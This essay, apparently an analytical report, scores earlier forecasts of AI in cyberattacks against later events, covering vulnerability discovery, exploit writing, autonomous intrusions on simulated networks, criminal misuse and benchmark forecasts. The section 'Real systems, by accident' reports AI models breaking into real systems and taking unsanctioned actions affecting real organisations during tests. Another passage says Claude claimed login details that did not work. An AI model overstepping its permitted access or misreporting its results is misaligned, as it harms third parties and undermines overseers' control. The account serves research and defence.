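Experts also thought that progress would depend on specialised data, which Buchanan et al. and Aksela et al. both considered scarce. In their Finnish study, Aksela et al. added that too few existing models solved similar problems. Their example of a vulnerability finder that attackers could already use was Shellphish's program from the 2016 contest, which was six years old by then.

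On this view, somebody would have to collect thousands of examples of flawed code, train a specialist model on them and connect it to a fuzzer. That would take years, and outsiders would probably see it coming.

### Models that could read code

The successful approach was a general language model that could read code and use ordinary programming tools. Its developers had already trained it on an enormous amount of software and writing about software, including descriptions of most known types of flaw. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for finding flaws, specifically for this work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the model's ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

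At first the results were poor. In 2023 and 2024, models could explain a vulnerability and write a plausible exploit, but they raised many false alarms and could not process enough code at once, according to *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* by Irregular, which tests the security of AI models.

AI systems began finding real vulnerabilities in the second half of 2024. That August, systems in the semifinal of a new DARPA contest found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. These systems combined language models with older methods, so it is unclear how much the models contributed. That autumn, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, which existing fuzzing had missed.

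In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that attackers could have exploited remotely. Irregular puts the ratio at roughly 50 false reports for every correct one, a precision of about 2%. But Heelan had used the model without any tools, and agents soon did better. By late 2025 Big Sleep's public list had more than 70 vulnerabilities, and Irregular had found three by accident while testing models on realistic software.

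### 77% or 86%

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software into which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA (2024) announced that the competing systems found 22 planted flaws in the semifinal and repaired 15. The organisers had planted 59 in total, according to an AIxCC presentation, so the systems found 37% of them.

For the final, in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, which is 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. Axios reported that they found 77%, based on an original count of 70 planted flaws. Later accounts say 86% because a review reduced the count to 63, as DARPA explained in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

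The rise from 37% to 86% probably exaggerates how much the models improved. Teams had another year to build their systems, and in the final they could run them on a commercial cloud service instead of in a tightly restricted environment (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The seven systems found the 54 flaws between them, so any one system may have found far fewer. Each scored project also came with ready-made programs for feeding it test inputs, which an attacker might have to write.

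Two of the contest's results are harder to discount: the systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and each task cost about $152 on average.

The competition did not settle whether language models would replace the older methods. Team Atlanta, which won, combined as many independent methods as it could. Trail of Bits, which came second, used language models only where conventional tools fell short, and avoided the most advanced models. Theori, which came third, let language models do as much as possible on their own. All seven systems still ran fuzzers, and in five of them the language model's attempts, including failed ones, gave the fuzzer better inputs to start from. So in 2025 the approach experts had expected was still of some use.

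### From twelve flaws to ten thousand

OpenSSL is a library of encryption code that protects much of the internet's traffic, and experts have examined it for decades. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers announced 12 new vulnerabilities. The startup AISLE had found all of them with its AI system, as its *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes. One was of high severity, one moderate and ten low, and three had entered the code between 1998 and 2000. An outside researcher also reported one of the 12, 33 days after AISLE did.

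AISLE was describing its own product, so its claims call for caution. However, OpenSSL's maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability, and they have no reason to favor the startup. AISLE's staff chose the targets and reviewed the reports on important targets, but they did not find the flaws.

A flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit. In late 2020, Buchanan and colleagues still considered writing exploits largely human work. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Heelan gave them a previously unknown flaw in a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of most web pages, and set six challenges with different goals and protections. The agents wrote more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six challenges and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most challenges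 took less than an hour, and a typical Opus run cost about $30.

Heelan cautioned that the JavaScript programs inside Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as the one the agents attacked. He also noted that the agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers mostly do, and did not invent new ways to defeat them.

He thinks AI is suited to writing exploits because a program can check whether an exploit works, so an agent can keep trying for as long as somebody pays for the computing. The 2018 rule of thumb from Brundage and colleagues, which favoured tasks with quick signals of progress, also suggested that AI would suit this work. That rule was a better guide than their bet on reinforcement learning, although developers also use reinforcement learning to train modern language models.

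In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model needed no specialised tools. Some of the flaws had survived for decades in code that fuzzers had tested for years.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. It scored 57.2 on a US government test of exploit writing, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's best public model and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. But in a separate academic test, it wrote working exploits for only 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities, or 17%.

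Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to a selected group of mostly large technology firms, for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic reported that within a month these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

### False alarms and familiar mistakes

Sceptics could point to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose bug bounty paid outsiders for reporting genuine flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that about 20% of the reports were AI-generated rubbish. Only 5% of that year's reports described genuine vulnerabilities. In January 2026, the day before OpenSSL's announcement, Stenberg said he was ending the bounty, which had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws since 2019.

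Yet curl also benefited from AI. AISLE found three of the six vulnerabilities fixed in curl's January release, and Stenberg credited AI-powered tools with leading to several hundred bug fixes. Anyone could paste a chatbot's answer into a report in a minute and hope for a payment, but AISLE had a reputation to protect and so had reason to check its findings.

False alarms are also much less of a problem for attackers than for maintainers. A maintainer has to judge every report, because ignoring a real one could be disastrous. If each of Heelan's 50 or so false alarms in 2025 took an hour to check, a volunteer would spend more than a working week on them to find one real flaw. An attacker can test each suspected flaw on his own computer and discard the failures, which takes only some computing time if the tests are automatic.

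An attacker can fail thousands of times in private, because an exploit only has to work when he uses it. This changes what forecasters could have learned from phishing, which had seemed much more forgiving of mistakes than attacks on software.

Another objection is that language models only find new examples of known types of flaw. A reader of Schneier's blog argued that they cannot work out a new type until a human has described it. In the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a former professional exploit developer reports a similar view from the best vulnerability researcher they know. The researcher expected agents to find working exploits in practically everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes, and pointed out that experts have never written down many of their techniques.

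The essay argues in reply that most exploit development isn't new science. In 15 years of paid work, its author found that the boring discoveries tended to have the most impact. If so, the objection is a good reason to think the very best human researchers will keep their jobs, but it gives people who run ordinary software little reason to feel safe.

Some critics thought the targets were too easy. Another of Schneier's readers said Ghostscript, one of Anthropic's examples, was so old and messy that any tool would find something in it. A commenter on AISLE's post relayed a claim that none of the 12 OpenSSL flaws affected Google's version of the library. These are fair objections to the idea that the models had surpassed the best human researchers, but finding flaws in old, messy code still matters because a lot of the world's software is like that.

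*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that software such as a printer's or a hospital's database was safe partly because experts could earn far more by finding a flaw in Chrome. Herley applied the same economic reasoning to attacks on people.

### When defenders got the model first

Project Glasswing made it possible to measure what a model like this does outside a test. In November 2026 Mosk published a study of IBM, which joined the project in May, and the 12 launch partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. He compared the change in their vulnerability disclosures with the change at other firms over the same period.

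The study's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's rules barred them from the model throughout. The study also used 26 large non-Chinese firms, but only until May 2026, because some may have received access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

| Change at firms with access | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
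| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases to tell | No clear change |

The main figure is a 120% increase, or about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month. The 40% in the other column is much smaller, partly because that comparison stops after two months of access, before the largest increases. The non-Chinese firms could also use the best public American models, which may have narrowed the gap. Neither figure compares using AI with not using it, because the Chinese firms had capable domestic models.

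The increase was probably not just a backlog of old reports. At the firms with access, the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas a backlog would have raised it. The number of flaws found by the firms' own staff rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

But these internal finds account for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so some of the increase may have come from public models or from more people looking for flaws. The 120% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the increase due to the firms' own use of the model.

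High-impact vulnerabilities rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file, roughly doubled. This partly answers sceptics who might have said the model was only a better fuzzer. It doesn't show that the model found new types of flaw, because a missing check is a very old mistake.

Mosk found no sign that attackers took advantage of the additional disclosures. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but this does not by itself show that attacks fell. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If disclosures doubled and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to about 0.9%, an effect Mosk calls dilution. He describes the fall in the share as suggestive.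 His data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

If defenders were removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of exploited flaws should eventually drop. Six months may be too short to see a drop, since attackers probably prepared many of the summer 2026 attacks before the launch.

Repairs kept up with the disclosures. Firms with access fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before, and the makers of the main Linux systems still typically shipped a fix within a day of publication. But this evidence covers only the flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms were publishing about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate it would take 21 months to publish 10,000, and the partners had found that many serious ones in the first month. The sceptics were right that people would become the bottleneck, but the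 volume of real flaws contributed more to it than false reports did.

Bounty hunters also shifted towards other companies' code. Mosk estimates that outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Few bounty hunters seem to have quit, and their move probably helped companies that had no access to the model.

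### Scoring the forecasts

The Finnish forecast held up best on timing. Aksela and colleagues expected attackers to start using AI to find vulnerabilities between December 2024 and December 2027. AI first found real vulnerabilities a few months before that window opened, and writing exploits with AI became cheap in January 2026, about a year into it. AI was therefore worth using for attackers at roughly the predicted time.

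The obstacles they named mattered little. General models had learned enough from ordinary code and writing about code that nobody needed a large collection of labelled flaws. But they were right that companies' efforts to fix their own bugs would speed up progress.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to help find software vulnerabilities sooner than it did. Their scenarios ran to February 2023, and in one of them AI used patterns in old vulnerabilities to find new ones and write exploits faster. Neural fuzzers could do part of this by then. But the first real finds with language models came about a year and a half after that date, and Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 had looked at past fixes to find similar mistakes came three years after it.

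Buchanan and colleagues did not predict a date, but they thought people would always have a significant role. That prediction already looks weak for the search for flaws, because Mythos Preview can find a flaw and write the exploit with little human guidance. People still choose the targets and approve the repairs.

The clearest underestimate was about scale. Musser and Garriott expected "incremental" gains for defenders unless there were further breakthroughs. They set two tests for a transformation. AI has not met the test of reducing the number of threats that need a human response, and the many newly found flaws have given people more to do. But by the summer of 2026, five years after they wrote, it had arguably met the other test, a meaningful change in how defenders work. They could fairly reply that general models that find flaws unaided are the kind of breakthrough they had excluded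 from their forecast.

None of these forecasts said how many flaws AI would find, so none can be scored strictly on scale. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have expected better fuzzers by the middle of the decade and prepared for them. That reader would have had little time to correct the expectation, because less than two years passed between the first flaws AI found in SQLite and the 10,000 that Anthropic's partners found in a month.

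## Attacks run by AI agents, and how fast attackers adopted AI

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one computer, but what he wants is often on another. He has to look around, collect access rights and move from machine to machine to reach it. Forecasters expected AI to take over this work last. Aksela and colleagues predicted that campaigns planned by AI were more than five years away, and Mirsky and colleagues expected AI to struggle with this middle stage of an attack.

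### Three simulated networks

Much of the public evidence on AI models' hacking skills comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested them since 2023. It first questioned models in chat, then gave them hacking puzzles, which test particular skills in isolation. In 2024 the best models could barely complete tasks for beginners. To test whole attacks, AISI built simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. On a range called The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's entire network. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours.

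In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of a cyber range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems.

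Both networks were easy targets. AISI gave the models access at the start and did not penalize them for setting off alarms, and nobody defended the networks. The designers had also left weaknesses for the models to find. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access. But the tests may have understated the models' abilities, because AISI capped the computing for each attempt and results were still improving at the cap.

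The third range, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had got in, although this time nobody had planted a way in.

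| Results published | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
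| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck, with only ten attempts each, but luck can't explain the jump on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing, while its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, whom Constantin quotes. De Zoete was surprised even though he had far better evidence than anyone had in 2022.

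Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. All 12 attempts were on the same network, so they are good evidence that the model can break into Zero Energy reliably, but much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could break into.

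Another evaluator, Irregular, found more uneven results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that a challenge's difficulty for people only roughly predicts its difficulty for a model.

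### Real systems, by accident

Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's case became public in July, when ABC News reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

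Anthropic found four cases of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious. In a separate AISI test, where the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

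These accidents weaken the objection that simulated networks are too easy. Zero Energy had no defenders, but it followed many of the rules of good security, which plenty of real organisations don't. In most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The accidents are therefore good evidence that an agent can get into a careless organisation, but not that it can get into one with a competent security team.

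### What developers caught

Criminals had started using AI in attacks before any model completed a cyber range. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) collected the cases known by October 2025. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands during an attack. In August, Anthropic reported that it had stopped a criminal who used Claude throughout an extortion campaign. Claude broke into networks, picked the data to steal, worked out how much to demand from each victim and wrote the threatening emails. Another hacker used Claude to create and sell ransomware.

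In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made decisions at a few points. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

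Attackers were using AI to carry out most of an intrusion at least seven months before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. The test set a stricter standard than a real attack does. AISI counted only runs in which the model did everything itself on one particular network, while a criminal can help the model when it gets stuck and try another company if it fails. At $168 per attempt, an attack that works one time in ten covers its computing costs if a successful break-in is worth more than $1,680.

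Schneier, Adkins and Evron wrote that agents were improving at every phase of an attack "faster than most of us expected". Their essay is useful as a list of incidents, but they overstate some of them. They call the 54 flaws in DARPA's contest new vulnerabilities, though the organisers had planted them. They also claim that agents "rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers", which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's failure on every "Elite" challenge a year later.

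Most misuse was more ordinary. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that attackers often add AI to methods they already use, and gain speed more than new abilities.

All such reports are limited to what a developer can see, which is how people use its own models through its own service. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware leaves no record with any developer, and a careful attacker can split the work into requests that look innocent. The reports show that some attackers were using AI by a given date, but not how many, and a rise in reported cases may only mean that the developer has started looking harder.

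These cases suggest that the Finnish forecast was too late on self-planned attack campaigns but still holds on autonomous malware. Aksela and colleagues expected self-planned attacks after December 2027, and Anthropic's reports describe something close to them more than two years earlier. People still chose the targets in the Chinese campaign, which counts in the forecast's favor, but by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra was finding its own route through an unfamiliar network. The Russian malware used a model only to write commands, so it was far less autonomous than an intelligent worm that spreads by its own judgment.

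Mirsky and colleagues' reasoning proved less accurate than the Finnish study's. They had assumed that a model would need training on the victim's network or a similar one. A general model doesn't need that training, because it can read what it finds and decide what to try next, much as a human intruder does.

### Why phishing reports did not jump

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found no surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A surge would be expected if attackers had been waiting for a tool that writes good English. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center did not receive notably more phishing reports in 2023 than in 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop.

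The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda took this to suggest that writing emails had never been what limited phishers. If losing free addresses cut attacks sharply, and free AI writing tools did not visibly increase them, then addresses were the scarcer resource. Herley made the same kind of argument about money mules.

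They also cited Herley's later argument, from 2012, that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose. These scammers have no use for more convincing emails, because a ridiculous story drives away everyone except the most gullible and so saves the scammer from wasting hours on people who will never pay.

The two researchers saw a precedent in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool an image-recognition program. A founding paper from 2013 had more than 18,000 citations, but after a decade of research on the attack, they knew of no documented case in which a malicious attacker had used the standard mathematical method to cause harm in a working system.

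Their figures are weaker evidence about spear phishing. AI could write a tailored email cheaply in 2023, but a tool that also researched the target and sent the email arrived only in late 2024, so a count for 2023 can't measure the effect of such a tool. Total counts also don't show changes in quality. If a criminal replaces 1,000 crude emails with 1,000 tailored ones, the number of attacks stays the same, but the number of victims may double. And a victim who never realises an email was fake won't report it to the FBI.

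Lukošiūtė and Swanda accepted that adoption might be gradual, and noted that developers had already reported some use of their models for phishing and for research on victims. Their evidence in early 2025 suggested that cheap writing alone had not caused a wave of bulk phishing. This is what one would expect, since bulk emails were already almost free.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Through the summer of 2026, attackers still seemed slow to adopt AI. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and that the timeline was "not years, it is months". Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but Martin reported that by 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) set out the sceptics' case, which included a similar point about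 an individual model, that no cyber catastrophe had followed the launch of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview.

On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. His agency's experts had still not seen the exploitation of vulnerabilities rise to match the number that companies were discovering, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

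Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks" against organisations in several sectors. These packages let an AI agent operate hacking tools, and security firms normally use them for authorised tests. Attackers had combined them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

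The most prominent package was Artex. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and it was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

The NCSC's two November statements probably describe different things, though they seem to conflict. The first was about attackers exploiting the large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. The second was about agents exploiting old weaknesses, and the agency said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers use was new. An agent can find within minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The dates also suggest that officials learn of changes late, since the agency announced at the end of November a rise that had begun in September.

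According to the NCSC, the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. They were also noisy and so easy to detect. Aksela and colleagues had predicted that an AI intruder's mistakes would trip alarms, and they were apparently right. But they overestimated how much that would matter to an attacker who can try many organisations with little effort, some of which have nobody monitoring their alarms.

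In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient.

### Was it AI?

Brundage and colleagues correctly warned in 2018 that investigators would struggle to tell whether an attacker had used AI. A stolen password looks the same whether a person or an AI guessed it, and a well-written email may come from a language model or a criminal who writes well. Investigators can be fairly sure only if an AI developer finds the attacker in its records, or if the attacker's software leaves recognisable traces.

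The count of known AI attacks is biased toward crude break-ins, because a noisy package such as Artex is easy to recognise. It will rarely include a spy who asks a chatbot to translate documents or improve a script. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, since ordinary automated tools were also fast. Once newspapers report widely on AI hackers, victims may also blame AI for attacks that didn't involve it. That would raise the count, while hidden use would lower it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

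Agents also make it harder to identify the attacker. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as the tools it prefers and the order of its steps. If a criminal gang and an intelligence service both use the same agent software, their habits may look alike. An attacker can also tell an agent to imitate another group's habits.

Even a perfect count of attacks that used AI would not show how much harm AI had caused. Suppose a country has 1,000 break-ins a month and attackers use AI in 50 of them. A year later there are still 1,000 a month, but attackers use AI in 500. Adoption has grown tenfold, but the same criminals are doing the same work with better tools. If the total had risen to 1,400, AI might explain the extra 400, but so might a new ransomware gang or a law that requires companies to report more incidents.

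The NCSC published no figure for its "marked rise", so outsiders can't make even this limited calculation. The statement is only weak evidence of additional harm, but it is good evidence that attackers had adopted AI, because the agency handles serious incidents and had said until then that attacks had not risen.

The most useful data would be total losses over several years, compared between organisations exposed to these tools and similar ones that are not. Mosk's study of 13 large technology firms came closest to this for software flaws, but those firms have unusually good security.

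### From demonstration to use

The gap between the first demonstration and reported use varies a great deal from one attack to another.

| Attack | First demonstration | Affordable use | Reported use by attackers | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2016 for tweets, 2021 for emails with a human editor | 2023 for writing, 2024 for the whole process | By early 2025 | No notable rise in FBI reports for 2023 |
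| Identifying authors | 2012 with samples from each candidate, 2026 without | 2026, for people who have published a lot | None in the official and developers' reports above | No figures |
| Research on people | 2023 for guessing personal facts, 2026 for unmasking accounts | The same years | By early 2025 for researching victims, none reported for unmasking | No figures |
| Finding new software flaws | 2024 | January 2026 for writing exploits | None in the official and developers' reports above | No doubling in exploited flaws at 13 large firms |
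| Whole intrusions | April 2026 without human help | 2026 | August 2025 with human help, a marked rise from September 2026 | No figures |

Attackers took longest to adopt AI for phishing. Their use of language models appears in developers' reports about eight years after the first program that wrote tailored tweets, or three to four years after the Singapore team's emails. For whole intrusions, the autumn's rise began five months after the first complete simulated attack. The table gives both dates for only three kinds of attack, which is too few to establish a trend. Attacks with blank entries may also be happening without being recorded. If a man uses a chatbot to unmask his former partner's anonymous account, the case will not appear in any agency's statistics, and she may never find out how he did it.

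The record partly supports the view that experts overestimated how fast attackers would adopt AI and underestimated what AI could do. The clearest cases of overestimated adoption are the polls of 2017 and 2019, which asked about the following 12 months. Apart from a few frauds, such as the one that used a cloned voice in 2019, there was little sign of AI attacks for much longer than that. On ability, the people who thought AI would struggle inside a network were wrong by years, and AISI was wrong about its own test by an unknown but evidently large margin.

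The view fits the more careful forecasts less well. Aksela and colleagues expected attackers to use AI for social engineering by December 2024, which agrees with the developers' reports. They also expected AI attacks to spread to less skilled attackers by December 2027, and the packages of autumn 2026 suggest that this has begun a year early. Their forecast that states would go first was less clearly right. The Russian malware, the extortion campaign and the Chinese spying campaign all came to light within five months in 2025, so the criminal was at most slightly behind the states.

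Like Buchanan and colleagues, they had good reasons to expect attackers to adopt AI slowly at first. Buchanan and colleagues thought only ready-made tools could speed this up, and security firms and hobbyists then built such tools, mostly for honest purposes. Attackers needed only to download them and connect them to a cheap model.

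## Whether other forecasters, and later ones, did better

Nearly all the forecasts scored so far came from people who worked on security or privacy and wrote before ChatGPT. Their mistakes might be specific to their field, or anyone might have made them before seeing a capable language model. Forecasts by outsiders and forecasts made since 2022 help distinguish these explanations.

### Mathematics problems and exam questions

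In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark tested how well programs recognised what was happening in videos, and the fourth tested how well they recognised what was in pictures altered to fool them.

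| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters had expected models to pass 50% on MATH in 2025, but models did so in 2022. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast surprisingly bold. Progress on altered pictures was slower than forecast, so the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every task.

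One language model, Minerva, raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). Minerva's results came out on the day the 2022 forecasts fell due. If they had come out a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

Nothing in the earlier scores pointed to such a jump. GPT-3, which the forecasters could look at, did badly on MATH. The benchmark's creators had also found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and they thought substantial progress would need better algorithms.

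The forecasters' errors are partly excusable because the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, and it used a website without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that models would score above 50.3% on MATH by 2026, a level models reached in 2022.

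People with no connection to security therefore misjudged the same technology at about the same time, and by at least as much as the security experts did.

### Forecasts after Minerva

Steinhardt registered his forecasts in July 2022, a few weeks after Minerva and four months before ChatGPT. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be lower and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be, so both results were well within the range he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better.

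Hypermind's forecasters had the same evidence and an extra month, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low. Their median was 72.5% while forecasting was still open. Steinhardt had publicly called that figure too low because combining two existing models would probably have scored higher.

A separate tournament in 2022 compared AI experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other subjects. It asked about 2024 and 2030, so in 2023 Steinhardt could judge the answers only provisionally, against newer Metaculus forecasts. By that measure, the AI experts looked better. In the first round, the superforecasters had failed to predict Minerva and gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Steinhardt notes that the experts may have done better only because they heard about Minerva in time.

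He had also expected experts to do worse than they did, because in casual conversation they had seemed to underestimate progress even more than the 2021 forecasters had. He suspects that people think harder when they have to write down a number and might win a little money. If he is right, some of the people who made vague security forecasts might have done better under those conditions. But Hypermind's forecasters gave numbers and could win prizes, and they still missed badly two years running.

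Steinhardt checked his reasoning as well as his scores. He had correctly expected the gain on MMLU to come from better general models, not from anything designed for the test. On MATH, he had forgotten that future models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. This small omission had little effect on his forecast because he had allowed for several other improvements.

### The security benchmark in the 2025 survey

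Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people answered. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks. Cybench tests security skills with tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw without guidance. The others covered machine learning research (RE-Bench), software repair (SWE-bench Verified), ordinary computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath).

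| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents expected models to fail 38% of the Cybench tasks, but the models failed 18%. Doubt about AI does not explain the error, because half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most were early in their careers, and AI Digest had recruited them through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a representative sample of security experts or the public.

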